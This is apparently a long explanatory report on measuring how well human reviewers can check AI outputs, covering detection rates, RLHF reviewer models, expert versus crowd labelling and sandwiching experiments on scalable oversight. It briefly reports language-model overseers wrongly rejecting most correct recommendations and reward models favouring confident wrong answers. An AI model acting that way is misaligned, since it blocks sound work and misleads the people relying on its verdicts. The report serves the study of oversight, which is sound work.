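# Estimating what a human overseer can verify before assigning review work

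## What verification capacity means and why review depends on it

Companies that build or use AI systems employ people to check what those systems produce. Developers use the verdicts to train or score a model, and businesses use them to decide whether an answer reaches a customer or an automated action goes ahead. Research papers call these people overseers, raters, annotators or teachers, depending on the field. Here, "reviewer" covers them all, and "output" means whatever they check, such as an answer, a summary or a change to a computer program. Most review pipelines give every reviewer's verdict equal weight. The alternative is to find out first what each reviewer can check, then assign work to match.

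### From output to verdict

Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a bug. The agent edits the code, runs some tests in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) and submits its change. A scheduler passes the change to a reviewer, who has to judge how good the fix is and whether it does harm, such as by opening a security hole. This example appears in the discussion beneath *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an essay on the cost of checking AI work. Before making a judgment, the reviewer needs to understand parts of the code base, the tests the agent added and the purpose of the change.

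In deployment, an approval puts the change into the product, while in training the verdict becomes a reward that makes the model more or less likely to write such changes again. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person halts or overrides single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people watch a system over many outputs in order to retrain or redesign it. A miss, meaning a faulty output that the reviewer approves, does its damage once in the real-time setting, but in training it rewards the model for faulty work. In both settings, the next stage often receives only the verdict, with no record of who gave it, how long they took or whether they understood the code.

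The best-known way to use reviewers' verdicts in training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show reviewers pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. In the last step, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reviewers never see most of the answers the reward model scores, so if they habitually overlook a fault in the pairs, the reward model can fail to penalize it in the rest. Where a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers now use that check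 directly in training. In Lambert's account, people remain essential at the edge of what models can do and for establishing ground truth. Checking is also hard in both of these areas.

### A property of four things together

Verification capacity is how well a particular reviewer can tell sound outputs of a particular kind from faulty ones, given the time available and the working conditions. A cardiologist with twenty minutes and the patient's records has a different capacity for checking an AI-written diagnosis than the same cardiologist with two minutes and a summary, and a different capacity again for checking a tax return. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) uses the term in nearly this sense, to mean a task-specific ability to detect a specified error without the automated checker that normally helps.

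The kind of output matters because some checks are much easier than the work they check. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, calls such checks bounded. A student who cannot solve an equation can still substitute a proposed solution and see whether it works. But judging a proof requires mathematical resources that take study to acquire. According to the paper, no bounded check exists for unfamiliar problems and research-level argument, and verification "collapses back into full competence".

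Reviewers with more time can find many faults that a quick look would miss. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people could eventually understand almost any single action of an early powerful AI if they spent enough time on it. However, they have many actions to check, so they must limit the labour spent on each, and that limit determines which faults are too subtle to find. Working conditions also matter. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three user studies on how displaying an agent's steps affects the people who verify its work. A display that focused on the steps gave participants useful context but could also give them reasons to rely on the agent too much, while the team's redesigned interface cut the time they spent finding errors.

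Throughput and headcount are easy to mistake for capacity. Throughput is the number of outputs a reviewer gets through in a period, however well they are checked, so a reviewer who starts to skim raises throughput while lowering capacity. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that when reports describe large volumes of AI-written code passing through human approval, the volume does not show how deeply the code was reviewed or whether the human step changed any verdict. Headcount is misleading in a similar way. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, where submissions rose by 59.8% between 2024 and 2025 and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who reconcile conflicting reviews and help reach decisions, grew by only 31.9%, so the average load rose from 11.6 submissions per chair to 14.1.

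Verification capacity is different from general ability. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI, treats verifying as a different and generally easier task than producing. Its example is a developer who cannot write an optimal sorting algorithm but can verify that one works. Sorting allows a bounded check, since anyone can run the program and look at the order, but the example does not carry over to a proof or a legal argument. *HAIF* also notes that no available person will be able to verify the work in some cases, and recommends automated testing and formal verification for them. A reviewer who is much less capable than the model can therefore still check some of its work reliably, while a brilliant reviewer may be of little use on an output outside their field.

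### What an approval is worth

Two rates describe a reviewer's capacity on one kind of output. The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs the reviewer rejects. Measuring either rate requires gold labels, which are verdicts treated as correct, usually because experts reached them without a time limit or an automatic test supplied them.

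Let one output in ten be faulty, and let two reviewers each reject 10% of the sound ones. The first catches 90% of the faults and the second 30%. For every 100 outputs, on average, their work looks like this:

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs rejected | 9 | 3 |
| Faulty outputs approved (misses) | 1 | 7 |
| Sound outputs approved | 81 | 81 |
| Sound outputs rejected (false alarms) | 9 | 9 |
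| Share of approved outputs that are faulty | 1.2% | 8.0% |

Before any review, an output has a 10% chance of being faulty. The first reviewer's approval brings that down to about 1.2% (1 in 82). The second reviewer's approval brings it down to 8.0% (7 in 88), which is hardly worth the reading time. A database that stores both verdicts as "approved" has thrown away most of what the first reviewer contributed. In general, if a share p of outputs is faulty, D is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

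$$\text{share of approved outputs that are faulty} = \frac{p(1-D)}{p(1-D) + (1-p)(1-F)}.$$

The reviewer matters more when the incoming work is worse. If half of all outputs are faulty, the two figures become 10% and 44%. In the original example, half of the first reviewer's rejections are right but only a quarter of the second's are, so a model trained on the second reviewer's rejections is penalized mostly for sound work.

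Plain accuracy shows almost none of this. The first reviewer gives the correct verdict on 90 of 100 outputs and the second on 84, a seemingly modest gap, and someone who approves everything unread would also score 90.

The detection rate alone is no better a guide, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every fault. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five language models as overseers on 19 tasks, with evidence of each planted error always in view. Each model detected 99.3% to 100% of the errors, but one wrongly rejected at least 58% of correct recommendations, and 96% when the recommendation came with a more elaborate account of how carefully someone had checked it. People may react differently to such accounts, but their detection rates would also leave out wrongful rejections.

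Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, handles the problem by splitting performance into two numbers. Imagine that every output leaves the reviewer with some impression of wrongness. Faulty outputs leave a stronger impression on average, the two ranges overlap, and the reviewer rejects whatever lies above a certain line. Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d-prime", measures how far apart faulty and sound outputs look to the reviewer, in standard deviations. The criterion is where the reviewer draws the line. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, then

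$$d' = z(\text{detection rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. The first reviewer has a d′ of 2.56 and the second 0.76; at zero, a reviewer cannot tell faulty from sound at all. Telling the second reviewer to be stricter would move the line and leave d′ where it was. To catch 90% of faults that way, this reviewer would have to reject about 70% of the sound outputs as well. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to people who watch for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

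### The assumption of one reviewer with fixed noise

RLHF reviewers compare answers where the two above approve or reject them, and the usual model of how people compare leaves no room for differences in capacity. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, set it out. If U is the true quality of an answer, a reviewer prefers answer i to answer j with probability

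$$\Pr(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[U(i) - U(j)]}}.$$

β represents the reviewer's reliability. At β = 0, the reviewer chooses at random. When the answers differ in quality by one unit, a reviewer with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a reviewer with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. Mistakes become more common as the answers get closer in quality, which is realistic, and Freedman and colleagues think this likely explains the model's popularity. They object that almost all deployed systems use a single β, as if all the feedback came from one person whose reliability never changed. They name three influential RLHF projects that used a single β even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

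Assuming a single β was convenient because it can be absorbed into the units of quality, leaving the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, attributes the model's appeal to its simple training objective, since fitting a reward model becomes logistic regression on differences in reward. Developers don't have to test the reviewers or record who made each choice, and they can pool labels from any number of vendors.

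The assumption may do little harm if reviewers' errors fall at random around the truth. If all reviewers agree on what good work is and differ only in β, the better answer still wins most comparisons, and enough labels will reveal the right order even though they distort the distances. However, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. That error always favours confident answers, so more labels from the same people only reinforce it.

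Differences in labellers' preferences cause a separate problem. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) explains that when labellers want different things, a single-reward model ranks answers by how often each beats the others, even with unlimited data. That ranking may not be the one that gives people the greatest average benefit. Estimates of verification capacity are relevant when labellers disagree because someone has missed something, but they cannot fix this problem, since no verdict is wrong.

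### What an estimate would have to beat

A pipeline should estimate capacity before it assigns work if, for the same money and hours of review, doing so lets fewer faults through than a simpler policy would, with no rise in false alarms. Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases estimates d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. Such a test would easily distinguish the two reviewers above, whose d′ differs by 1.8, but it takes 200 verdicts from one reviewer on one kind of output, on cases whose correct answers are already known. Statistical models of reviewers can extract some of the same information from ordinary verdicts.

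The simplest way to assign review work is at random, which requires no knowledge of the reviewers. How much an estimate of their capacity improves on this depends on how the reviewers differ. Suppose there are 10,000 outputs, split equally between two kinds, and 1,000 are faulty. Two reviewers have opposite strengths, each catching 90% of the faults in one kind and 30% in the other. Random assignment catches 60% of the faults overall and misses 400, while giving each kind to the reviewer who is good at it misses 100. Testing both reviewers on both kinds takes 800 verdicts, or 8% more review work, which is a small addition for 300 fewer misses.

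Now suppose that one reviewer is better at both kinds and has time for only half the outputs. On average, 400 faults get through whichever half that reviewer checks, so the test doesn't improve assignment unless some outputs are more likely to be faulty than others, or would do more harm if they were. The pipeline's operators could still use the test to decide whose approvals to check again.

Another alternative is to give each output to several reviewers, but how much this helps depends on the reviewers' capacities, which the policy ignores. If three reviewers each catch 30% of faults and their errors are independent, a majority vote catches only 22%. This is fewer than one reviewer would catch alone, because each is more likely to miss a fault than to see it. If a single objection is enough to reject an output, the three catch 66% of faults, but the false alarm rate rises from 10% for one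 reviewer to 27% for the group. Extra reviewers help even less when all three share a blind spot.

The remaining option is to have experts review everything. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and up to $120 for software engineers to help train AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. At the engineers' top rate, spending half an hour on each of 10,000 outputs would cost $600,000. Some buyers clearly can pay. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. But experts are scarce even for buyers with enough money. Lambert describes data vendors with a limited supply of people, and buyers who must book work in mathematics and coding weeks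 ahead. Freedman and colleagues present an algorithm that weighs each teacher's reliability against the price of asking. Using experts for everything also assumes that a credential predicts how well a reviewer will detect errors in the kind of output at hand.

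## What experts catch that other reviewers miss

Experts can cost many times what other reviewers cost, so the case for assigning work by expertise depends on how much more they catch. Most of the evidence comes from labelling, in which people sort or rate texts and researchers compare the results with gold labels. Labellers, unlike reviewers, see no proposed answer, but someone who would have picked the wrong label would have trouble noticing that a model's choice of that label was a mistake.

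### When several cheap labels match one expert

In a classic study, *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) found that averaging a few cheap labels could match an expert's judgement. They paid anonymous workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to label text in five tasks. In one, workers scored 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for six emotions, such as anger and joy. Six experts had already scored the same headlines. A single expert's scores correlated at 0.58 with the average of the other experts' scores, and a single worker's at 0.42. Averaging four workers' scores raised the correlation to 0.59. All 7,000 ratings cost $2 in total.

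The number of workers needed to match an expert varied by emotion. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten fell slightly short.

On another task, the crowd caught an expert error. Workers read 177 sentences containing the word "president" and chose which of three meanings it had. Their majority vote differed from the gold label on one sentence, where nine of the ten workers disagreed with a label that wrongly marked the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

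Snow and colleagues chose tasks that non-experts would find natural and could learn. Anyone who reads English can tell a sad headline from a cheerful one, so a worker's mistakes probably come from haste or personal quirks more than from ignorance.

### What a vote cannot remove

Averaging works on some errors and not on others. Suppose each reviewer's score equals the true score plus two errors: an error b that everyone shares, and a personal error with variance σ² that is independent of everyone else's. The average of n reviewers then has an expected squared error of

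$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Adding reviewers reduces the effect of errors that vary from person to person, but not the effect of errors they all share. If none of the reviewers knows that two drugs interact, a hundred of them will approve the prescription as readily as one.

The same thing happens with verdicts. Suppose each reviewer gives the right verdict 80% of the time on four outputs in five, but only 30% of the time on the fifth, which takes knowledge few reviewers have. One reviewer is then right 70% of the time overall, and a majority vote of five is right 79% of the time. If reviewers had the same 70% chance on every output, a vote of five would reach 84% and larger votes would approach 100%. Here accuracy never exceeds 81% and settles at 80% as the vote grows, because a large majority vote is almost always right on the easy outputs and almost always wrong on the hard ones.

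The shortfall on fear could be a shared error of this kind, or it could just mean that the task needed an eleventh worker.

### How the gap changes with the task

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating the effect of difficulty, because it compares an easier and a harder task on the same sentences. Crowd workers, students, a language model and an expert labelled 1,000 German sentences from restaurant reviews. In the easier task, annotators picked a topic, such as food or service, and the sentiment towards it. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the topic. Three crowd workers and three students labelled each sentence, and a majority vote settled the label. The team then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on 924 other sentences that two experts had labelled. The scores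 below are F1 scores for one of those models, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes both missed and spurious labels.

| Source of the training labels | Topic and sentiment | Topic, sentiment and exact words |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Language model | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 |

Replacing crowd workers with an expert improved results by less than one point on the easier task and by six points on the harder one. With a different training method, the gain on the harder task was almost thirteen points. Agreement among the crowd workers fell from 79 on the easier task to 32 on the harder one, while agreement between the two experts who labelled the test sentences fell only from 87 to 72.

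Two of the students misread the guidelines and marked topics that a sentence never mentioned as "neutral", which lowered their group's agreement on the easier task to 63. The vote seems to have corrected most of these errors, since a model trained on the student labels did about as well as one trained on the crowd's.

However, some of the expert labels' advantage may come from earlier rounds of checking. One doctoral student produced them by reviewing existing labels that they had helped curate, accepting 1,333, revising 92 and deleting 10.

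The gap between experts and other reviewers also widens when a judgment depends on context. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen, 2025) measured how well experts agreed with each other, and crowd workers with each other, on whether comments from banned Reddit forums targeted a person or group. It used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Pairs of experts averaged 0.58 and pairs of crowd workers 0.36. The experts reached 0.65 and the crowd 0.14 on whether the target was someone in the conversation, which takes some attention to who is replying to whom. But the crowd agreed more than the experts did on whether a comment targeted a religion, at 0.75 against 0.61.

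A majority vote of five crowd workers again recovered much of the loss, agreeing with the experts' joint verdict at 0.58. The experts here were the three authors, who had refined the guidelines over several rounds of discussion. Their agreement therefore reflects practice with these rules as well as any general skill, and ordinary reviewers in a pipeline could get the same practice.

Experts disagree on some judgments too. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares how three experts, a group of crowd workers and several language models rated 200 conversations on 21 questions. In each conversation, one person describes a problem and another offers support. The experts' median agreement with each other was 0.58, measured by a version of kappa that penalizes near misses less. Their median agreement with Gemini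 2.5 Pro, a much older Google model, was 0.60. The crowd workers were less reliable. On questions where the experts agreed more with each other, the model also tended to agree more with them (a correlation of 0.67), but this pattern was much weaker for the crowd workers (0.17).

Experts agreed more on questions whose answers were easier to see in the text. Their agreement was 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice, but only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings.

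Low agreement of this sort can come from unclear instructions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), three doctoral students, applied the same written rules as 165 crowd workers and 13 language models to texts from 14 political science studies. The crowd workers agreed with the doctoral students less than the recent models did. Specialists in two of the subjects also labelled some of the texts, and the team found no systematic sign that they differed from the doctoral students more than the students differed from one another. When the team rewrote one study's vague rules, agreement among the three students rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale similar to kappa. If reviewers disagree, it may therefore make sense to improve the rules before hiring an expert, since that costs less.

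### Questions that a search engine does not answer

Unlike these tasks, GPQA demands a lot of specialist knowledge. Experts wrote its 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that searching the web would not give away the answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarizes the original human results. Skilled people from outside the field spent an average of more than 30 minutes on each question, with unrestricted use of the web, and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. People who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65%.

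The raw percentages understate the gap in knowledge because guessing raises the lower score more. If people who do not know an answer pick at random, a score of 34% corresponds to knowing about 12% of the answers, and a score of 65% to knowing about 53%.

Models have since passed both groups. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the best model scored 39% when the benchmark appeared in late 2023, and models exceeded the expert range within roughly a year. By September 2026 the best score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* was 95.45%, and the company had stopped testing new models on it because so many scored near the top. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Both scores are for Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts generally answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The human percentages above come from a broader set of questions,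 so they are not directly comparable with these scores.

An expert who can solve a problem most of the time may still be a poor judge of a model that nearly always solves it. Suppose a model answers 95% of a set of questions correctly, while an expert working unaided answers 74% correctly and rejects any output that differs from their own answer. Out of 100 outputs, the expert would catch nearly all of the five faulty ones but also reject about 25 sound ones, so five in six rejections would be mistaken. An expert who reads the model's reasoning before deciding should do better than that.

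### Whether credentials predict capacity

People who say they are experts may be no more accurate than people who don't. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, had 73 people read Reddit comments and decide whether "they" meant several people, one specific person or nobody in particular. The crowd workers, all native English speakers, got 68.5% right if they had declared skills in "English language" on Prolific, a recruitment platform, and 69.0% if they hadn't. A small group of local students, whom Hartmann chose for their results in linguistics classes, got 80.8%, although English was their second language.

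Two problems weaken the comparison. Prolific's label was vague, and people could tick it without having studied any linguistics, so the result is better evidence about people who declare a linguistics background than about linguists. The local group had only seven students, and its lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two of the seven had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have helped them with this pronoun in particular.

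Hartmann also selected people by performance, dropping anyone who did worse than chance on comments that made sense only in the original thread, then keeping the more accurate half of those who remained. This group averaged 78.5%. The figure probably overstates how well the method works, because Hartmann used the same answers to pick people and to score them. However, 18 of the 20 people picked were crowd workers whom Hartmann could not have distinguished from the rest by the declared credential.

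A majority vote among the students and the self-declared experts scored 86.2%. Roughly a dozen voters judged each comment, and on average they were right about 70% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have scored above 90%, so some of the errors must have been shared. The participants' remarks suggest one such error. Many classed "everyone" and "no one" as referring to nobody in particular, although the instructions called them plural. Hartmann concluded that the instructions were inconsistent and revised them. The best language model, Kimi K3, scored 94.5%, and only one person, a local student with 95.7%, beat it.

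The experts in GPQA had much more informative credentials, because these were in the same field as the question, and they scored nearly twice as high as the outsiders. A pipeline that relies on credentials should at least use ones it can confirm and that match the subject of the output being reviewed.

### Ruling options out

Sometimes no reviewer is qualified to judge the whole output, because it spans more fields than one person can master. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama point out in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025; ICLR 2026) that narrow specialists can still help. A cardiologist who cannot name a patient's illness may be sure that it is not heart disease. A judgment that rules out an answer in this way is called a complementary label.

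The method needs questions with K possible answers, each of which belongs to one specialist's field. For every question, the pipeline picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether the answer lies in their field. If the specialist says yes, the question is settled, and otherwise one option is ruled out.

To score a model against the options that specialists ruled out, let A be its accuracy. When the model is right, its answer can never be the ruled-out option. When it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong options, and the random choice of specialist makes each of these equally likely to be the one ruled out. The model therefore lands on the ruled-out option with probability (1 − A)/(K − 1). If q̂ is the share of questions on which it avoids that option, rearranging gives an estimate of its accuracy:

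$$\hat{A} = (K-1)\,\hat{q} - (K-2).$$

With 400 four-option questions, the chosen specialist will say yes to about 100 and no to about 300. If the model avoids the ruled-out option on 270 of the 300, q̂ is 0.9 and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7. The raw 90% would be far too high, since a model guessing at random would still avoid the ruled-out option 75% of the time.

A "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the estimate is less precise. Its standard error in this example is about 5 percentage points, against 2.6 for 300 full answers. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of one full answer takes 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. That is about four here, but 71 with 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time. Combining these labels with the questions on which a specialist said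 yes, and giving more weight to the more precise set, lowers the standard error in the example to about 3.4 points.

The method behaved as the mathematics predicts in the paper's tests. On medical exam questions, a model's accuracy estimated from 300 complementary labels was 92.7%, the same as when measured with the full answer key. On a small set of Japanese financial reports, which models had to sort into 16 industries, the estimate was too noisy to be useful. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways of combining language models, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

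The team used no real specialists. It simulated them by generating labels from existing answer keys, so they never made mistakes, and the formula is sensitive to mistakes. If 5% of the ruled-out options in the example were in fact correct, the estimate would fall from 70% to 61%. Anyone using the method would still have to find out how reliable each specialist's rejections are. The method also assumes that fields do not overlap and that the question has a fixed list of answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended work can fit this form, such as debugging, where each engineer confirms that the bug did not start in their component.

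To decide whether to approve a single output, a pipeline could send it straight to the specialist whose field contains the model's answer, and treat a yes as approval and a no as rejection. This is more direct than random assignment, which makes sense when the same labels have to score many models, because the labels then do not depend on any one model's answer.

### When expertise matters most, and where experts fail

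The results above favour paying for an expert when spotting a fault takes particular knowledge that none of the other available reviewers has. Adding more of their votes doesn't help catch that kind of fault, and on GPQA neither time nor a search engine helped much. When a careful reader could spot the fault and reviewers miss it through inattention, several cheaper reviewers or a short period of practice may work nearly as well as an expert. When the rules leave the verdict open, an expert mostly adds one more opinion.

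The knowledge a reviewer needs can be very narrow. In *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of questions about chemical reasoning, eight chemists answered the same 600 questions and averaged 73.3%. One of them scored 94.1% on questions within their own domain. "Chemist" is therefore too broad a category for assigning this work.

A panel of such specialists has an advantage over a crowd, though. At least five of the eight chemists chose the labelled answer on 94.0% of the questions. That figure would have been about 86% if each chemist had an independent 73.3% chance of choosing it on every question. Their mistakes overlapped less than they would by chance, as you would expect from people who know different parts of a subject. When two or three of them got the same question wrong, they usually chose different wrong answers.

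Experts also misjudge claims within their own specialty. *DeepFact* (2026) recruited doctoral-level researchers to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each had published as first author on the topic and chose, from six reports, the three they felt most confident about. They knew that their full payment depended on passing hidden tests. On a small set of claims with gold labels, they gave the correct verdict 60.8% of the time. Of all these studies, this one is the closest to reviewing AI outputs, and the accuracy is low given the researchers' expertise and incentive. The paper attributes it to the limited time available for complex claims.

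Experts' mistakes also get into the gold labels, even in a dataset like GPQA, which cost about $120,000 to produce and paid experts nearly $100 an hour. In an essay on an NYU website, one of GPQA's creators explains that experts who tried each other's questions disagreed with the question's author 35% of the time. In a quarter of those cases, the expert answering the question described a mistake of their own, which leaves up to 26% of the questions collected open to doubt. One expert praised a question on quantum computing, but another noticed that it attached a property to the wrong kind of object. The question went into the dataset with that error uncorrected and a wrong coefficient as well.

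*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports a more drastic case, in which experts audited several physics benchmarks, repairing some questions and discarding others. On PHYBench, where 87 of 100 questions remained, one model's score rose from 39.5% to 87.6%. Discarding the other 13 questions alone could have raised it to 45% at most, so nearly all of the rise came from repairs. Anyone who tested reviewers against the original labels would have marked many correct verdicts as mistakes.

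## Whether non-experts can check expert-level work with help

When experts are scarce, people running a review pipeline can try to get more out of non-expert reviewers by giving them help. This help usually comes from an AI model, often the same one whose work is under review. Researchers call the wider problem of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do scalable oversight. To test a method, researchers need reviewers who lack the necessary knowledge and someone who has it to mark their work.

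### How sandwiching works

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed an experiment of this kind in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test and sets out what each party may do.

The non-experts understand the task and make an honest effort, but they lack some knowledge or skill they need to do the work reliably or to check it. They are allowed to question the model, prompt it in different ways or retrain it, but they cannot consult the experts or read what experts have written on the subject. The model has most of the necessary knowledge but cannot be relied on to use it as people want. The experts can judge the work properly, but they take part only after the non-experts have finished.

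Suppose people with no medical training want a language model to give only sound medical advice. They might ask it each question in several ways and accept only the answers that stay the same. They adjust their method until they are convinced it works. Doctors then examine the model's advice and compare it with the advice of a model trained under their own supervision. The closer the two models' advice is, the better the method. If the method falls short, the researchers change it and start again.

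The goal is a method that works the first time without experts marking the answers, because future models may do work that no expert can mark. The non-experts therefore have to get the answers right and know when their answers are reliable.

### The first test

Bowman and colleagues simplified the design. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. One task used MMLU, a set of practice exam questions, many of which require specialist knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages. The exam questions had no time limit. All questions in both tasks had four options.

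The model was an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters, much weaker than current ones. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| | Exam questions | Stories, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, vote weighted by confidence | 78.0 | 86.0 |
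| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did clearly better than people alone or the model alone. Each result comes from only four people, though. The team hired five for each task but left out one who did far better than the rest without help (84% on the exam questions, 89% on the stories), since someone like that hardly needs the model's knowledge. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, but nobody could give that feedback to people reviewing a model that outperforms every expert.

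The model's help made people overconfident. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, overtaking their accuracy. Even when the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Participants said it helped to ask the model about individual facts, or to reset the conversation and see whether the model contradicted itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation for some of the gain. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages in conversations that led to a correct answer and 5.60 in those that led to a wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent no messages. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

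If cross-examination had produced most of the gain, we would expect longer conversations to go with better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. We can't tell from the transcripts how much cross-examination helped, because hard questions may have caused both the long conversations and the mistakes.

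A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. With four options, someone who scores 57.2% alone and guesses whenever they don't know the answer must know about 43% of the answers. If they give those answers and copy the model on the remaining 57% of questions, where it is right 57.2% of the time, their accuracy is

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.756.$$

The participants scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the questions that people could not answer were probably harder for the model too. If so, copying the model's answers would have scored somewhat less, and participants must have gained the rest by questioning it.

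This strategy raises scores as long as the person and the model know different things. But it detects a wrong answer only when the reviewer already knows the right one, so the detection rate is the share of the model's errors that are on questions the reviewer can answer. That share shrinks as models learn more. If a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, including all 43 that the reviewer knows, the two together score 95%. That score is high, but the model would get it alone, and the reviewer has approved all five errors.

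The length of the conversation made no difference on the stories. Recchia and colleagues point out that people who had not had time to read a story would seldom have known the answer themselves. But several checked the model by asking for a quotation and then looking for it in the text, which takes no expertise. This kind of help is more promising for review because it gives reviewers something they can verify without trusting the model.

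### Twenty minutes of online research

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants would rarely know the answer in advance. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each of them 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two options. For each one, participants

1. said how likely they thought each option was;
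2. saw an answer from GPT-4, with its reasoning, and updated their estimate;
3. spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI;
4. gave a final estimate.

The participants knew that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It answered 75% of the questions correctly. A randomly chosen half of the participants also received six questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer.

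The group with this guidance scored 73% and the group without it 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accepting every answer without doing the research would have scored 75%.

The research also made people more confident in the model's answers, even when these were wrong. Over the whole process they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but not enough to stop them moving towards the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Many participants who found nothing against the answer took that as evidence for it. One, who could not follow a legal question, wrote: "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

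If a reviewer would probably miss a contradiction, finding none is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a search finds nothing against an answer 95% of the time when the answer is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. A reviewer who was 75% sure of the answer before the search should be only 78% sure after finding nothing.

The guidance was mediocre. Specialists reviewed the suggested questions for the twelve answers GPT-4 got wrong and judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In the first of two waves of participants, people with guidance did slightly worse than those without it (72% against 74%). The gap disappeared in the second wave, where participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but that wave was smaller.

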